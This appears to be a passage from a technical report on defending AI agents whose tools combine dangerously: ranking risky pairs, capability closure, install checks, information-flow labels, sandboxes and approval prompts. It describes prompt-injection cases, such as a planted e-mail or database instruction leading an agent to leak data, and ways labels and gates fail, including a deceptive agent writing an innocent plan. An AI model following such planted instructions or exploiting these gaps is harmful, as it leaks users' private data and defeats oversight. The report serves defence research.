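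Feng and colleagues use a stricter standard. They build test cases by combining a type of harm, a method of attack and a setting such as e-mail or code hosting, and they run a sample of these combinations. A program then checks the records and the final state of the system for evidence of the harm. Merely stating a harmful intention doesn't count as a violation. These checks give more reliable results, but each case needs a working environment and its own checker. An operator could use plans to shorten the list and then apply the stricter test to what remains.

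A plan with little drift is much weaker evidence of safety. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive agent could write an innocent plan and do something else. A more ordinary problem is prompt injection, where the attacker's text often arrives after the agent has made its plan. In the earlier mail example, the agent would plan to read and summarise the morning's messages whether or not it had a tool for sending mail. It would see the stranger's instruction only after opening the mailbox. SkillFuzz would probably not flag that pair of tools, so operators also need a way to rank combinations by what an outsider could do with them.

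### A rule for ranking combinations

A simple rule for such attacks is to multiply three numbers:

priority = installs together × sensitivity of the sink × exposure of the source

"Installs together" is the number of agents that have both tools. The sink's sensitivity is how much harm its action could do, so a tool that can e-mail anyone rates higher than one that posts only to colleagues. The source's exposure is how easily a stranger can put text into it. Multiplying the three makes sense because the danger disappears if any is zero. The npm simulation gives some support for this, since multiplying downloads by centrality worked better there than using either alone.

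Suppose a company runs 100 agents that draw on the 20 tools from the earlier example. Every agent has all five tools that read private data, so adding any text source and any sender completes the trifecta. The four text sources and three senders make 12 pairs, and each pair accounts for five of the 60 dangerous triples. The table uses invented agent counts and ratings from 1 to 3.

| Text source (exposure) | E-mail to anyone (sensitivity 3) | Customer portal (2) | Internal chat (1) |
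|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages (3) | 40 agents: **360** | 10 agents: 60 | 80 agents: **240** |
| Public bug reports (3) | 10 agents: 90 | 5 agents: 30 | 30 agents: 90 |
| Suppliers' documents (2) | 30 agents: **180** | 20 agents: 80 | 25 agents: 50 |
| Staff wiki (1) | 50 agents: **150** | 10 agents: 20 | 90 agents: 90 |

The company should first test web pages with e-mail. The four highest-scoring pairs, in bold, are a third of the pairs but account for 65% of the total score. The most common pair, the staff wiki with internal chat, only ties for fifth place because outsiders can't easily write to the wiki and the chat stays inside the company. Within each pair, the tester should start with whichever private reader holds the most sensitive data.

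The ratings are rough, and small changes can change the order of the pairs. If the company rated internal chat 2 instead of 1, web pages with internal chat would score 480 and move to the top. Reviewers should try a few plausible ratings and test any pair that ranks near the top under at least one of them.

A catalogue operator may know how many people installed each tool but not which tools they have together. If 40% of users have one tool and 30% have another, multiplying the shares gives an estimate of 12% who have both. The true figure may be much higher for tools that are useful for the same job, such as a mail reader and a mail sender. Agent programs could report anonymous counts of pairs to give a better estimate. Starting with popular tools can also keep the list manageable, since KnotScryer's strict search found only 13 chains among ClawHub's 1,062 most popular skills.

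A new tool with no installs would score zero however dangerous it was, so the operator can assume a minimum number of installs for each new tool until real figures arrive. Rankings also go out of date when tools change. Kraishan found that the MCP registry holds no tool definitions, so its records won't show when a tool that used to read files gains the ability to send them. The operator has to check the definitions directly and recalculate the scores when a definition changes.

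Finally, the operator should test some pairs chosen at random from the bottom of the ranking. This makes it harder for an attacker to predict which pairs will go untested and shows whether harmful pairs were rated too low. If repeated tests of 59 such pairs find no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the low-ranked pairs would fail the same tests.

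## Checking whole sets of tools, in the catalogue or at installation

Testing combinations by running an agent is slow, so even a good ranking leaves most of them untested. A program that only compares what the tools can do needs no agent or test accounts, and it can check a whole installed set almost instantly. But it finds only the kinds of danger someone has defined for it, and it can produce more warnings than a user will read.

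### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Wang and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Daryl McCullough, who showed that connecting two systems with a property called noninterference can produce a system without it. Noninterference means that people with only public access can't learn anything about secret activity from what they see.

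Two counting machines show how this can happen. Each one receives secret signals, sends out others at random, and then publicly displays whether the total number received and sent is odd or even. Nobody can infer from one machine's display what it received, because the random signals could have made the total odd or even. But if each machine receives everything the other sends, and both stop counting at the same moment, their totals will match unless a machine has also received a secret signal from elsewhere. If one displays "odd" and the other "even", anyone who sees both displays can tell that such a signal arrived.

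*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves a similar result for agents' capabilities. The proof needs only three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule: an agent with both *a* and *b* also gets *f*. The sets {*a*} and {*b*} are each safe because the rule needs both *a* and *b*. Combining them gives {*a*, *b*, *f*}, which is unsafe. In the mail example, *a* is reading the mailbox, *b* is sending mail, and *f* is leaking the user's messages to a stranger.

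Per-tool review can miss forbidden capabilities because some rules need more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, any forbidden capability that a set of tools could reach would also be reachable from one of those tools alone, and per-tool review could find it.

Spera concludes that checking components separately can't guarantee that the whole is safe. This is slightly too strong, because a reviewer who rejects every tool with capability *b* also rules out *f*.

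Spera acknowledges that the mathematical pattern is old but offers new evidence of how common such rules are. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% had at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary steps, so the figure doesn't show how often combinations are dangerous.

### Working out what a set can do

To check a set, a program calculates its closure, which is everything the set's capabilities make possible under the rules:

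1. List the capabilities of all the tools in the set.
2. Find a rule whose requirements are all on the list, and add its result to the list.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.
4. Report the set as unsafe if the list contains a forbidden capability.

Suppose an agent has a mail reader, a tool that saves notes as files, and a scheduler that runs any script it finds in a certain folder. Someone has written four rules:

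- Outside text and file writing allow a stranger to plant a file.
- A planted file and script running allow a stranger to run code, which is forbidden.
- A stranger who can run code can send data out.
- Private data, outside text and sending data out allow data theft, which is forbidden.

| Round | What the program adds to the list |
|---|---|
| Start | Private data, outside text, file writing, script running |
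| 1 | A stranger's file |
| 2 | **A stranger's code** |
| 3 | Sending data out |
| 4 | **Data theft** |
| 5 | Nothing, so the program stops |

The set allows data theft even though none of the three tools was built to send data. If any one of them were removed, the program would reach neither forbidden capability, so a check of each pair would find no problem. A simple search for Willison's trifecta among the tools' labels would also pass the set.

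The calculation is fast. The program keeps a count of the unmet requirements for each rule. Each new capability lowers the count for the rules that require it, and a rule takes effect when its count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules that have at most *k* requirements each, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *m* × *k*. For example, 50 capabilities and 200 rules with up to three requirements each take about 650 small steps.

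Removing a tool can never make a safe set unsafe in this model, so the program needs to run again only when someone adds or changes a tool or adds a rule. This wouldn't hold for a tool that protects the others, such as one that asks for approval, but Spera's rules don't cover such tools. The same method can show which capabilities a user could safely add next. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows how to update that fuller analysis after a rule changes without recalculating all of it.

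### Why not list every bad combination in advance?

A catalogue operator might prefer to publish a list of dangerous combinations. The shortest useful list would contain only minimal unsafe sets, meaning those that become safe if any one tool is removed. The three tools above form one such set.

Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. Nobody knows a fast method for any coNP-complete problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which is still an open question.

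But this claim is almost certainly wrong, because Spera's definition gives a fast test. The test is to calculate the closure of the whole set, then the closure of the set with each member left out in turn, which takes four calculations for the three tools above. If the problem were coNP-complete, this test would prove that P = NP. Spera's proof relies on another problem that has an equally simple test. The follow-up repeats the claim.

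The practical conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. There can be far too many minimal unsafe sets to list. Suppose a harm needs ten conditions, and either of two tools can meet each one. The 20 tools then form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. With 20 conditions, 40 tools form over a million. Most known patterns need only two or three conditions, which keeps the number lower, but Zhao and colleagues' capability counts still gave about 37.6 million dangerous triples. A program that checks one installed set needs only the labels of the tools in it and a short list of rules.

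Both the theorem and the algorithm assume that the rules are known. If a rule is missing, the program can label a dangerous set safe. For instance, a reviewing skill's approval can lead an agent to install something harmful, but the program will detect this only if somebody has written a rule for it. The program can also label a safe set dangerous, because it applies a rule whenever the rule's requirements are present, while a real agent may refuse to take the step.

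### What researchers found on Android

Researchers have already tried checking combinations of Android apps on a large scale. Android gives each app its own permissions, but apps can send each other messages called intents. An app without permission to see the user's location may therefore receive it from an app that has permission.

Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues built *COVERT* (2015), a tool that models each app once and then checks the models of a group of apps together. In their example, a malicious app without permission to make calls gets a badly written app to ring a premium-rate number. They examined over 500 apps and suggested that users could refuse to install certain combinations. But COVERT was slow. When the team behind DIALDroid, a rival tool, ran it on 57 apps, it crashed after 26 hours.

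Bosu, Liu and colleagues, in *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017), ran DIALDroid on 110,150 apps, which form about 6.1 billion pairs. Examining the apps one at a time took about 6,340 machine-hours, but matching them took 82 minutes. Only 3,372 apps put sensitive data into messages, so DIALDroid could ignore every pair in which neither app did.

The table shows the problems they found among the 100,206 apps from Google Play.

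| What happens to the sensitive data | Pairs | Sending apps |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver lacks permission to see it and passes it on | 16,712 | 33 |
| The receiver lacks permission to see it but doesn't pass it on | 1,032,321 | 62 |
| The receiver has permission to see it and passes it on | 6,783 | 21 |

Reading the 16,712 worst pairs at 15 minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work, but correcting the 33 sending apps would fix every pair. One prayer-times app, for example, sent the user's location in a message that 1,540 other apps could receive.

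Many of these leaks were minor. "Passes it on" includes writing the data to a log or settings file on the phone, which accounted for 97% of leaks in the full collection. When Bosu and colleagues counted only data sent over the web or by text message, 325 of the 16,712 pairs remained. They also examined ten problem pairs by hand. In five, the receiving app declared that it accepted more kinds of data than its code could handle, so the message might do nothing or crash the app.

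In *MR-Droid*, Liu, Cai and colleagues studied 11,996 popular apps and found about 13 million pairs that could communicate. On average, each app could communicate with about 10% of the others, so their program could drop the remaining pairs. It then ranked the communicating pairs by whether they passed data, gave an app access it lacked permission for, or exchanged messages that few other apps could receive. The whole process took about 25 hours on 15 machines.

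The program rated six pairs as high-risk for collusion, and manual checks confirmed all six. It rated 169 as medium-risk, and 14 of those were colluding. In one confirmed case, an app for sharing building plans passed the user's name, e-mail address and password to another app from the same developer. The researchers checked ten of the 13 million low-risk pairs and found no collusion, but ten pairs are too few to show much about how many cases the ranking missed.

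A good score on test apps can also be misleading. *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, developed with Intel Security, that caught 114 of 120 colluding pairs of test apps and wrongly flagged 7 of 120 other pairs. At the same error rate, it would raise about 750,000 false alarms on MR-Droid's 13 million pairs. The researchers knew of no colluding apps outside laboratories at the time. *Android Inter-App Communication* (Wang and Wu, 2018) reports that older rules based only on permissions also raised many false alerts among 2,644 harmless apps.

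Bosu and colleagues intended DIALDroid for marketplace owners and suggested that companies could also use it to check apps before allowing them on employees' phones. The published work describes research prototypes, and it is unclear whether any app store adopted pairwise checks.

Operators of agent catalogues can copy part of this approach by examining each tool once, storing its capabilities, and matching sources with sinks later. But they can't easily exclude pairs that have no way to communicate, as MR-Droid did, because an agent can copy almost any text from one tool into another. They also can't always remove the risk by changing the tool that sends the data. An Android developer can stop an app from sending the user's location to other apps, but a mail reader has to show the agent the mail.

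### Checks at installation

Wang and colleagues designed an installation check that uses SkillReact's eight capability labels and ten forbidden patterns. It has two modes.

The first mode is a quick check that runs when a user adds a skill. The program pools the capabilities of the whole set and looks for patterns that weren't there before. It blocks the installation if a new pattern is critical, such as credential theft, and warns the user if the pattern is less serious. The second mode lists every existing skill that forms a forbidden pattern with the new one, along with the text or code behind each label. Together, the two modes took less than a millisecond per installation on the full collection of 1,520 skills.

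The gate produces few alerts because it reports each pattern only once. If a user already has one skill that reads files and another that sends data, the gate does not warn of data theft when they add another sending skill, even if the old one could post only to colleagues and the new one can e-mail anyone. The second mode would report the new pair, made up of the file reader and the added skill.

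Blocking critical patterns could stop many harmless installations. Wang and colleagues' counts imply that, of the 651 skills that passed the single-skill check, 212 could send data out and 64 used credentials. About seven in eight random sets of 20 of these skills would contain at least one of each, and so trigger a block for credential theft. But the auditor upheld only 5 of the 20 credential-theft flags in the sample. A warning would therefore be more sensible than a block until the labels improve.

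SkillReact's check is also simpler than Spera's. It compares labels with fixed patterns but doesn't work out what new capabilities the tools could create together. It would need another pattern to detect the full danger of combining the mail reader, note saver and scheduler.

Toxic flow analysis, which the security company Invariant Labs introduced in 2025, looks for dangerous sequences of tool calls that an agent could make. It considers whether each tool brings in untrusted text, handles sensitive data or could send data out. The company, now part of Snyk, included the analysis in MCP-scan, a scanner that users can run on the MCP servers configured on their own machines, so they don't have to wait for a catalogue to offer such a check.

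The user's machine is also the better place for the final check, because a catalogue operator usually doesn't know what else a user has installed, especially from other catalogues. The operator can help by publishing reliable labels, so that each user's program doesn't have to guess what a tool does. If catalogues use different labels, somebody has to translate them before the check. When an agent chooses its own skills during a task, the program must check the set again each time the agent adds one, which is practical at a millisecond per check.

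### What to do with 42 warnings

A set of 20 tools has 190 pairs. If SkillReact's second mode flagged 22.25% of them, as it did in the ClawHub collection, the user would get about 42 warnings. If 4% of pairs were really dangerous, about 8 of the warnings would be correct and 34 would be false alarms.

| Tools in the set | Pairs | Warnings in all | Correct warnings, at 4% | Warnings when the last tool is added |
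|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 190 | 42 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 273 | 49 | 11 |

These rates come from a whole registry and may not match those among the tools one person installs. People choose tools that suit their work, so someone who handles documents and correspondence may have many tools that read files or send messages. The rates also cover only skills that had passed the single-skill check.

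Few users will study 42 warnings if four out of five are wrong. Someone who installs tools one at a time would see the warnings gradually, but the twentieth tool would still trigger about four at once. The user would probably learn to click through them, including the correct ones.

Language models could remove many of the false alarms before the user sees them. In Wang and colleagues' audit, keeping only the flags that at least one of the two models judged valid would have left 57 of the 200, including all 39 that the human auditor upheld. At those rates, the user would see about 12 warnings instead of 42, and about 8 of them would be correct. However, the auditor had seen the models' answers, so this filter may remove more real dangers than the audit suggests.

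Grouping the warnings by sender would also help, because at least 95% of the pairs that SkillReact flagged include a skill that can send data out. A random set of 20 skills from that collection would have six or seven senders, so the user could make six or seven decisions instead of 42. For each one, the program could list the files, passwords and settings that the other tools can read, and ask whether the user needs that sender.

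Removing one sender would clear about six warnings on average. If two tools do the same job, the user should keep the one that can reach fewer recipients. If the user can't do without a sender, the remaining option is to restrict what it may send and to whom while the agent runs.

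## Limiting what a combination of tools can do

In the 20-tool example, three tools can send data out, and each of the 60 dangerous triples contains exactly one of them. A company can put a gate, a program that examines each call and can refuse it, in front of each of those three tools. The three gates then cover all 60 triples, and nobody has to list or test the triples.

### Three gates for sixty triples

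The number of tools the company must gate depends on the smallest set that includes at least one member of every dangerous combination. In this example, that set is the senders, the smallest of the three risky groups. If the company left one private reader, one text source and one sender ungated, those three tools would form a dangerous combination, so it has to gate every tool in at least one group.

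| Tools | Dangerous triples | Senders to gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 40, with the same mix | 480 | 6 |
| 80, with the same mix | 3,840 | 12 |
| The 12,230 tools that Zhao and colleagues collected | about 37.6 million | 190 |

Other patterns of harm can change which group to gate. Suppose a tool that installs software is dangerous with any text source. The company could gate the installer and the three senders, or it could gate the four text sources, and either option takes four gates. With two installers, gating the text sources would still take four gates, while gating the installers and senders would take five. But a program can check whether an address is on an approved list much more easily than whether an incoming message contains a hidden instruction, so the option with the fewest gates isn't always the best.

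A gate should also work when the model has been fooled. OpenAI advises companies to ensure that authorization and policy controls still work when agents are mistaken or misaligned. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't meet that standard, because the model may ignore it.

A gate that refuses everything makes the tool useless. The designs below differ mainly in how much useful work they still allow.

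### Fewer tools and separate sessions

The simplest design gives the agent only the tools that its current task needs. For chains known to be dangerous, Li and colleagues suggest a version in which the agent program never shows the agent all the skills in a chain at once. Even limiting the agent to six of the 20 tools, chosen at random, would reduce the number of dangerous triples available to it from 60 to about one on average, although 42% of such sets would still contain at least one.

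In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a better filter, which uses a model to remove the tools a task doesn't need before work starts. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions, the filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. It can't stop every attack, because some tasks need both a source and a sink.

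A company can also split the work into sessions that each start with an empty context. In the example, a session without senders has 17 tools, one without text sources has 16, and one without private readers has 15. An agent can then use any two of the risky capabilities together, but never all three.

This fails if text passes between sessions. If the first session writes a summary to a file and the second reads it, the stranger's instruction may be in the summary. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, limit what one session can pass to another. In their example, a support agent needs information from a public bug report, so it starts a temporary session to read the page. That session may return only a ticket number, plus a severity and an affected component, each chosen from a fixed list. This output can't contain an instruction, although an attacker could still make a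 trivial bug look urgent.

### Sandboxes and the Rule of Two

A sandbox with network limits can connect only to approved addresses. The limit applies to every tool inside it, including unlabelled ones, so adding a tool creates no extra work. The sandbox can also keep private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. It also describes a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. This prevents an agent from hiding stolen data in the address of an image.

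An agent can still leak data through an approved address. For example, if the sandbox allows connections to GitHub, the agent may be able to put private data in a public pull request. A tool that runs on a provider's computer is also outside the sandbox, which can only allow or block the connection to it.

Meta's rule turns these ideas into a test for a whole session. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

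- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent shouldn't work without supervision if a task requires it, in one session, to process untrusted input, access sensitive data or systems, and change state or communicate externally. The operator of a mail assistant could remove the untrusted input by accepting mail only from trusted senders, remove the access to sensitive data by using a test mailbox, or let the assistant write only to trusted recipients.

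The rule is close to Willison's trifecta, but [C] is broader because it includes changes as well as messages. The rule would cover the GitLab attack described earlier if the operator counted the user's computer as a sensitive system. If the software ran in an empty sandbox, the agent would have only [A] and [C], which the rule allows.

Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session. An agent could research a topic on the web and then open internal files, as long as it loses the ability to communicate before opening them. The switch must be permanent for that session, because any planted text stays in the context.

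An operator can apply the rule with very rough labels, because each property only has to be marked yes or no. But the rule treats all private data alike, and a mail assistant that reads and replies to strangers' messages breaks it in normal use.

### Following one task through the labels

If a user asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a manager, the task needs all three properties. An information-flow label records who may read a piece of data and whether it came from a trusted source. A program can use the label to decide whether to allow the message.

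FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every message and tool result such a label. For mail, the readers can be the sender and the recipients. Suppose the mailbox contains one message from a colleague, Ana, and the stranger's message asking for password-reset mail.

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Ana's message | Ana, the user and the manager | No |
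| The stranger's message | The stranger and the user | No |
| A summary of both messages | The user | No |

The last row follows from a simple rule for combining data. If *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data, then

(*R*₁, *t*₁) combined with (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

Only people who may read both messages may read the summary, and one untrusted part makes the whole result untrusted.

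The gate in front of the mail sender then checks the call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool to send data if the agent used only trusted data to decide to make the call and to choose the recipient, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

With an ordinary agent, the model reads both messages, so its whole context becomes untrusted. If the model then tries to forward the password-reset mail to the stranger, both conditions fail and the gate blocks the call. Unfortunately, the gate also blocks the summary for the manager, because the context is untrusted and the manager isn't a permitted reader of the stranger's message.

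FIDES solves this by hiding the mail from the model that plans the work:

1. The planning model calls the mail reader. FIDES stores the text and shows the model only a name for it, such as "#read_emails_0".
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is stored under that name.
3. FIDES stores the summary under a new name with the label from the last row of the table.
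4. The planning model calls the mail sender with the manager's address and the name of the summary. Only the user's request influenced this decision, so the first condition holds. FIDES inserts the text and sends it.

The stranger's instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything. At worst it writes a bad summary.

Some tasks depend on the content of the mail. If the user wants a calendar entry only when someone has asked for a meeting, the second model can return only yes or no. The operator may decide that one yes-or-no answer is too small to carry an attack and pass it to the planning model. The planning model can also open the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the gate restricts what it does next.

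CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes more of the plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its design. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program before any tool runs. For the mail task, the program would read the mail, ask the second model for a summary, and send the summary to the manager. Text in the mail can't add a step, because the program is written before the mail is read. An interpreter runs the program and records the sources and permitted readers of every value.

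The stranger's message could still change a value. If the user asked the agent to send the summary to "the project lead named in the mail", the message might lead the second model to return the stranger's address. The program would be the same, but the address would be labeled as coming from untrusted mail, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call.

Both systems build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed separating the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text. Newer systems apply the labels in different places. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through both the model and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether such data influenced a tool's sensitive inputs.

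### Why the number of combinations stops mattering

A label system has to store only one current label for an agent's context, however many calls the agent has made. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for APPA. Each result can only remove readers or lower the trust level, and the order of the results makes no difference. The gate compares the next call with the current label and needs no record of which of the many possible chains of calls produced that label.

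The operator of the 20-tool agent therefore labels 20 tools and writes rules for the few that need a gate. A new tool needs one more label, however many combinations it creates. The program also has to check each call as it happens, but this work grows with the number of calls rather than the number of combinations.

Operators can start using APPA before they have labelled every tool. APPA marks data from an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent keep working with it. When the data reaches a gate, an approved program must work out the label, or the gate refuses the call. Operators can therefore start by labelling the tools whose data most often reaches a sender.

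Linear growth is less certain when several agents work together. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls to study label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until the agents can do little. Spreading the tools over more agents reduced label creep because each agent's context picked up fewer labels. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced it further.

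If every agent can talk directly to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Having fewer connections reduces the monitoring, but agents must then pass data through one another, which spreads sensitivity labels. In one simulation, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points. The simulation used no language models, so the effects could be quite different in size in real systems.

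### What the protection costs

In 2025, FIDES stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo, but it also stopped a lot of useful work. With GPT-4o, an unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four settings, while FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent with labels and gates but no hidden text completed 42%. Stronger models used the hidden text better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES was 16 percentage points ahead of the ordinary agent with gates.

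According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable.

Newer tests of CaMeL are less favourable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on professional tasks with five models. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

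Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attacks against each model in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. On these figures, adding protection to GPT-5.5 would reduce the number of tasks it completes without preventing any successful attacks. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can keep rewording a message until it works. The researchers cite a large test of such adaptive attacks, which found some that worked against every leading model, so an operator who relies on the model alone is still at risk.

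Much of the loss may come from what happens after a gate blocks a call. APPA suggests remedies that would make the call acceptable, such as completing a missing step, removing private details or reading the untrusted text in a temporary session. On a set of 20 office workflows, unprotected agents completed 90% to 92.5% of runs, and 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With APPA, agents completed 88% to 90%, and no attacks succeeded in 600 runs. With one model, completion fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary sessions.

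The same study tested FIDES as Microsoft now offers it in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. FIDES completed 36% to 46% of runs, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote its policies themselves and left out several rules that the workflows tested, such as exact recipients and required approvals. The results do show that how well labels protect depends on the rules that use them.

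#### How often a person must step in

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair because many real agents ask the user before every action that could do harm. Labels can save the user work by showing which actions don't need approval. The team counted the approvals needed on the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed. Prudentia, the team's successor to FIDES, gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them.

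| Agent, using o3-mini | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and gates | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data once. If a trusted colleague's message lists ten jobs, the user can approve the message instead of ten separate actions.

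The extra computation is harder to estimate. Kolluri and colleagues say that defences of this kind use more tokens, but in their tests on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia took between 11% fewer and 13% more turns than an ordinary agent, depending on the model and site. CaMeL also requires someone to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because its planning model writes the program before it sees any results.

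### Where labels fail

The perfect scores depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but an operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. An operator may also fail to recognise that a tool is a sender, and that tool would then have no gate.

FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeL also assume that the tools are trustworthy. A malicious tool could secretly send data while it runs, and a poisoned tool description would reach the planning model as trusted text. Each tool therefore still needs its own review, even in a system that uses labels.

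A tool that is both a source and a sink can get past a simple gate. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it in a single call. Before the call, the agent has read nothing private, so a gate that checks only the current label allows the call. APPA works out what the label would be after the tool had read the ledger, and blocks the call if the recipient isn't allowed to see the ledger. This requires an accurate description of what the tool reads. For a general command line, the only safe description is that it may read anything and send it anywhere.

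Data can lose its labels when it passes through shared memory or files. In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, one FIDES configuration didn't check what passed from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded when the prompts encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions.

Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Each agent ran CaMeL. The coordinating agent put text from the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database then led the third agent to e-mail the applicants' details to an outside address. To fix this, the researchers built multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. It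 stopped every attack in their benchmark but lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Some harms don't involve a forbidden flow of data. A stranger's message can make a summary misleading even if the summary goes to the right person. In the trust-transfer cases described earlier, labels would help only if the operator treated the reviewing skill's approval as untrusted. An agent can also reveal a secret through its choice of action. If it contacts a clinic only when a test result is positive, anyone who sees the contact learns the result, whatever the message says. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

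Other rules concern the order of events. A security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, or require the agent to close every incident ticket that it opens. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it can't naturally express the second rule. CaMeLoT checks the planning model's whole program against such rules before any tool runs. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the model how, and the model can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

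### What phones and browsers did

Phone and browser makers also chose to limit what software can do, because they couldn't examine every combination. Since 2015, Android has asked the user when an app first requests access to something sensitive, such as the phone's location. But it doesn't ask about internet access, the main way an app can send private data elsewhere. Any app that declares a need for internet access gets it.

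This protects a user who refuses the location request but does little for one who accepts, because the app can then send the location anywhere or pass it to another app, as some apps in Bosu and colleagues' study did. Researchers built TaintDroid, a label system for Android that followed private data through running apps.

Browser extensions such as ad blockers and password managers have to work on almost every site, so they request permission to read and change every page the user visits. That one permission gives them access to private data and strangers' text, as well as ways to send data out. Users can't easily tell whether a request is honest, because dishonest requests look the same. Firefox's newer add-on format already had declared permissions when Mozilla had to remove the 23 add-ons described earlier.

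Chrome has since let users restrict an extension to certain sites, or to the moments when they click on it. The click restriction works for an extension that someone uses occasionally, but it leaves an ad blocker of little use because ads need to be blocked automatically.

A single approval of a command line or general web browser covers nearly everything an agent could do. Operators can often replace these with narrower tools. For example, an agent that only needs to report its results could have a tool that posts only to one internal channel, which removes the need to check recipients.

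## Approving actions while the agent runs

A user may still want a call to go ahead after a gate blocks it, so many agent programs let a person approve it on the spot. Some also require approval where there is no gate. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

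The person approving an action often has little information about what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script lets the script do anything its author wrote. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

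### Prompts per day

The number of prompts is the number of actions multiplied by the share that needs approval, so an agent with 40 tools produces no more prompts than one with 20 if it takes the same actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three reached a person.

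Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If an agent takes about two actions a minute in that time (an invented but plausible rate), it takes nearly 500 each workday. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) spent about eight seconds on each decision, which gives an estimate of the time each prompt takes.

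| What a person must approve | Prompts a day, one user | Prompts a day, company of 1,000 | Time a day, whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 500 | 500,000 | 1,111 hours |
| Actions that leave the sandbox | 36 | 36,000 | 80 hours |
| Actions that an automatic reviewer can't settle | 0.15 | 150 | 20 minutes |

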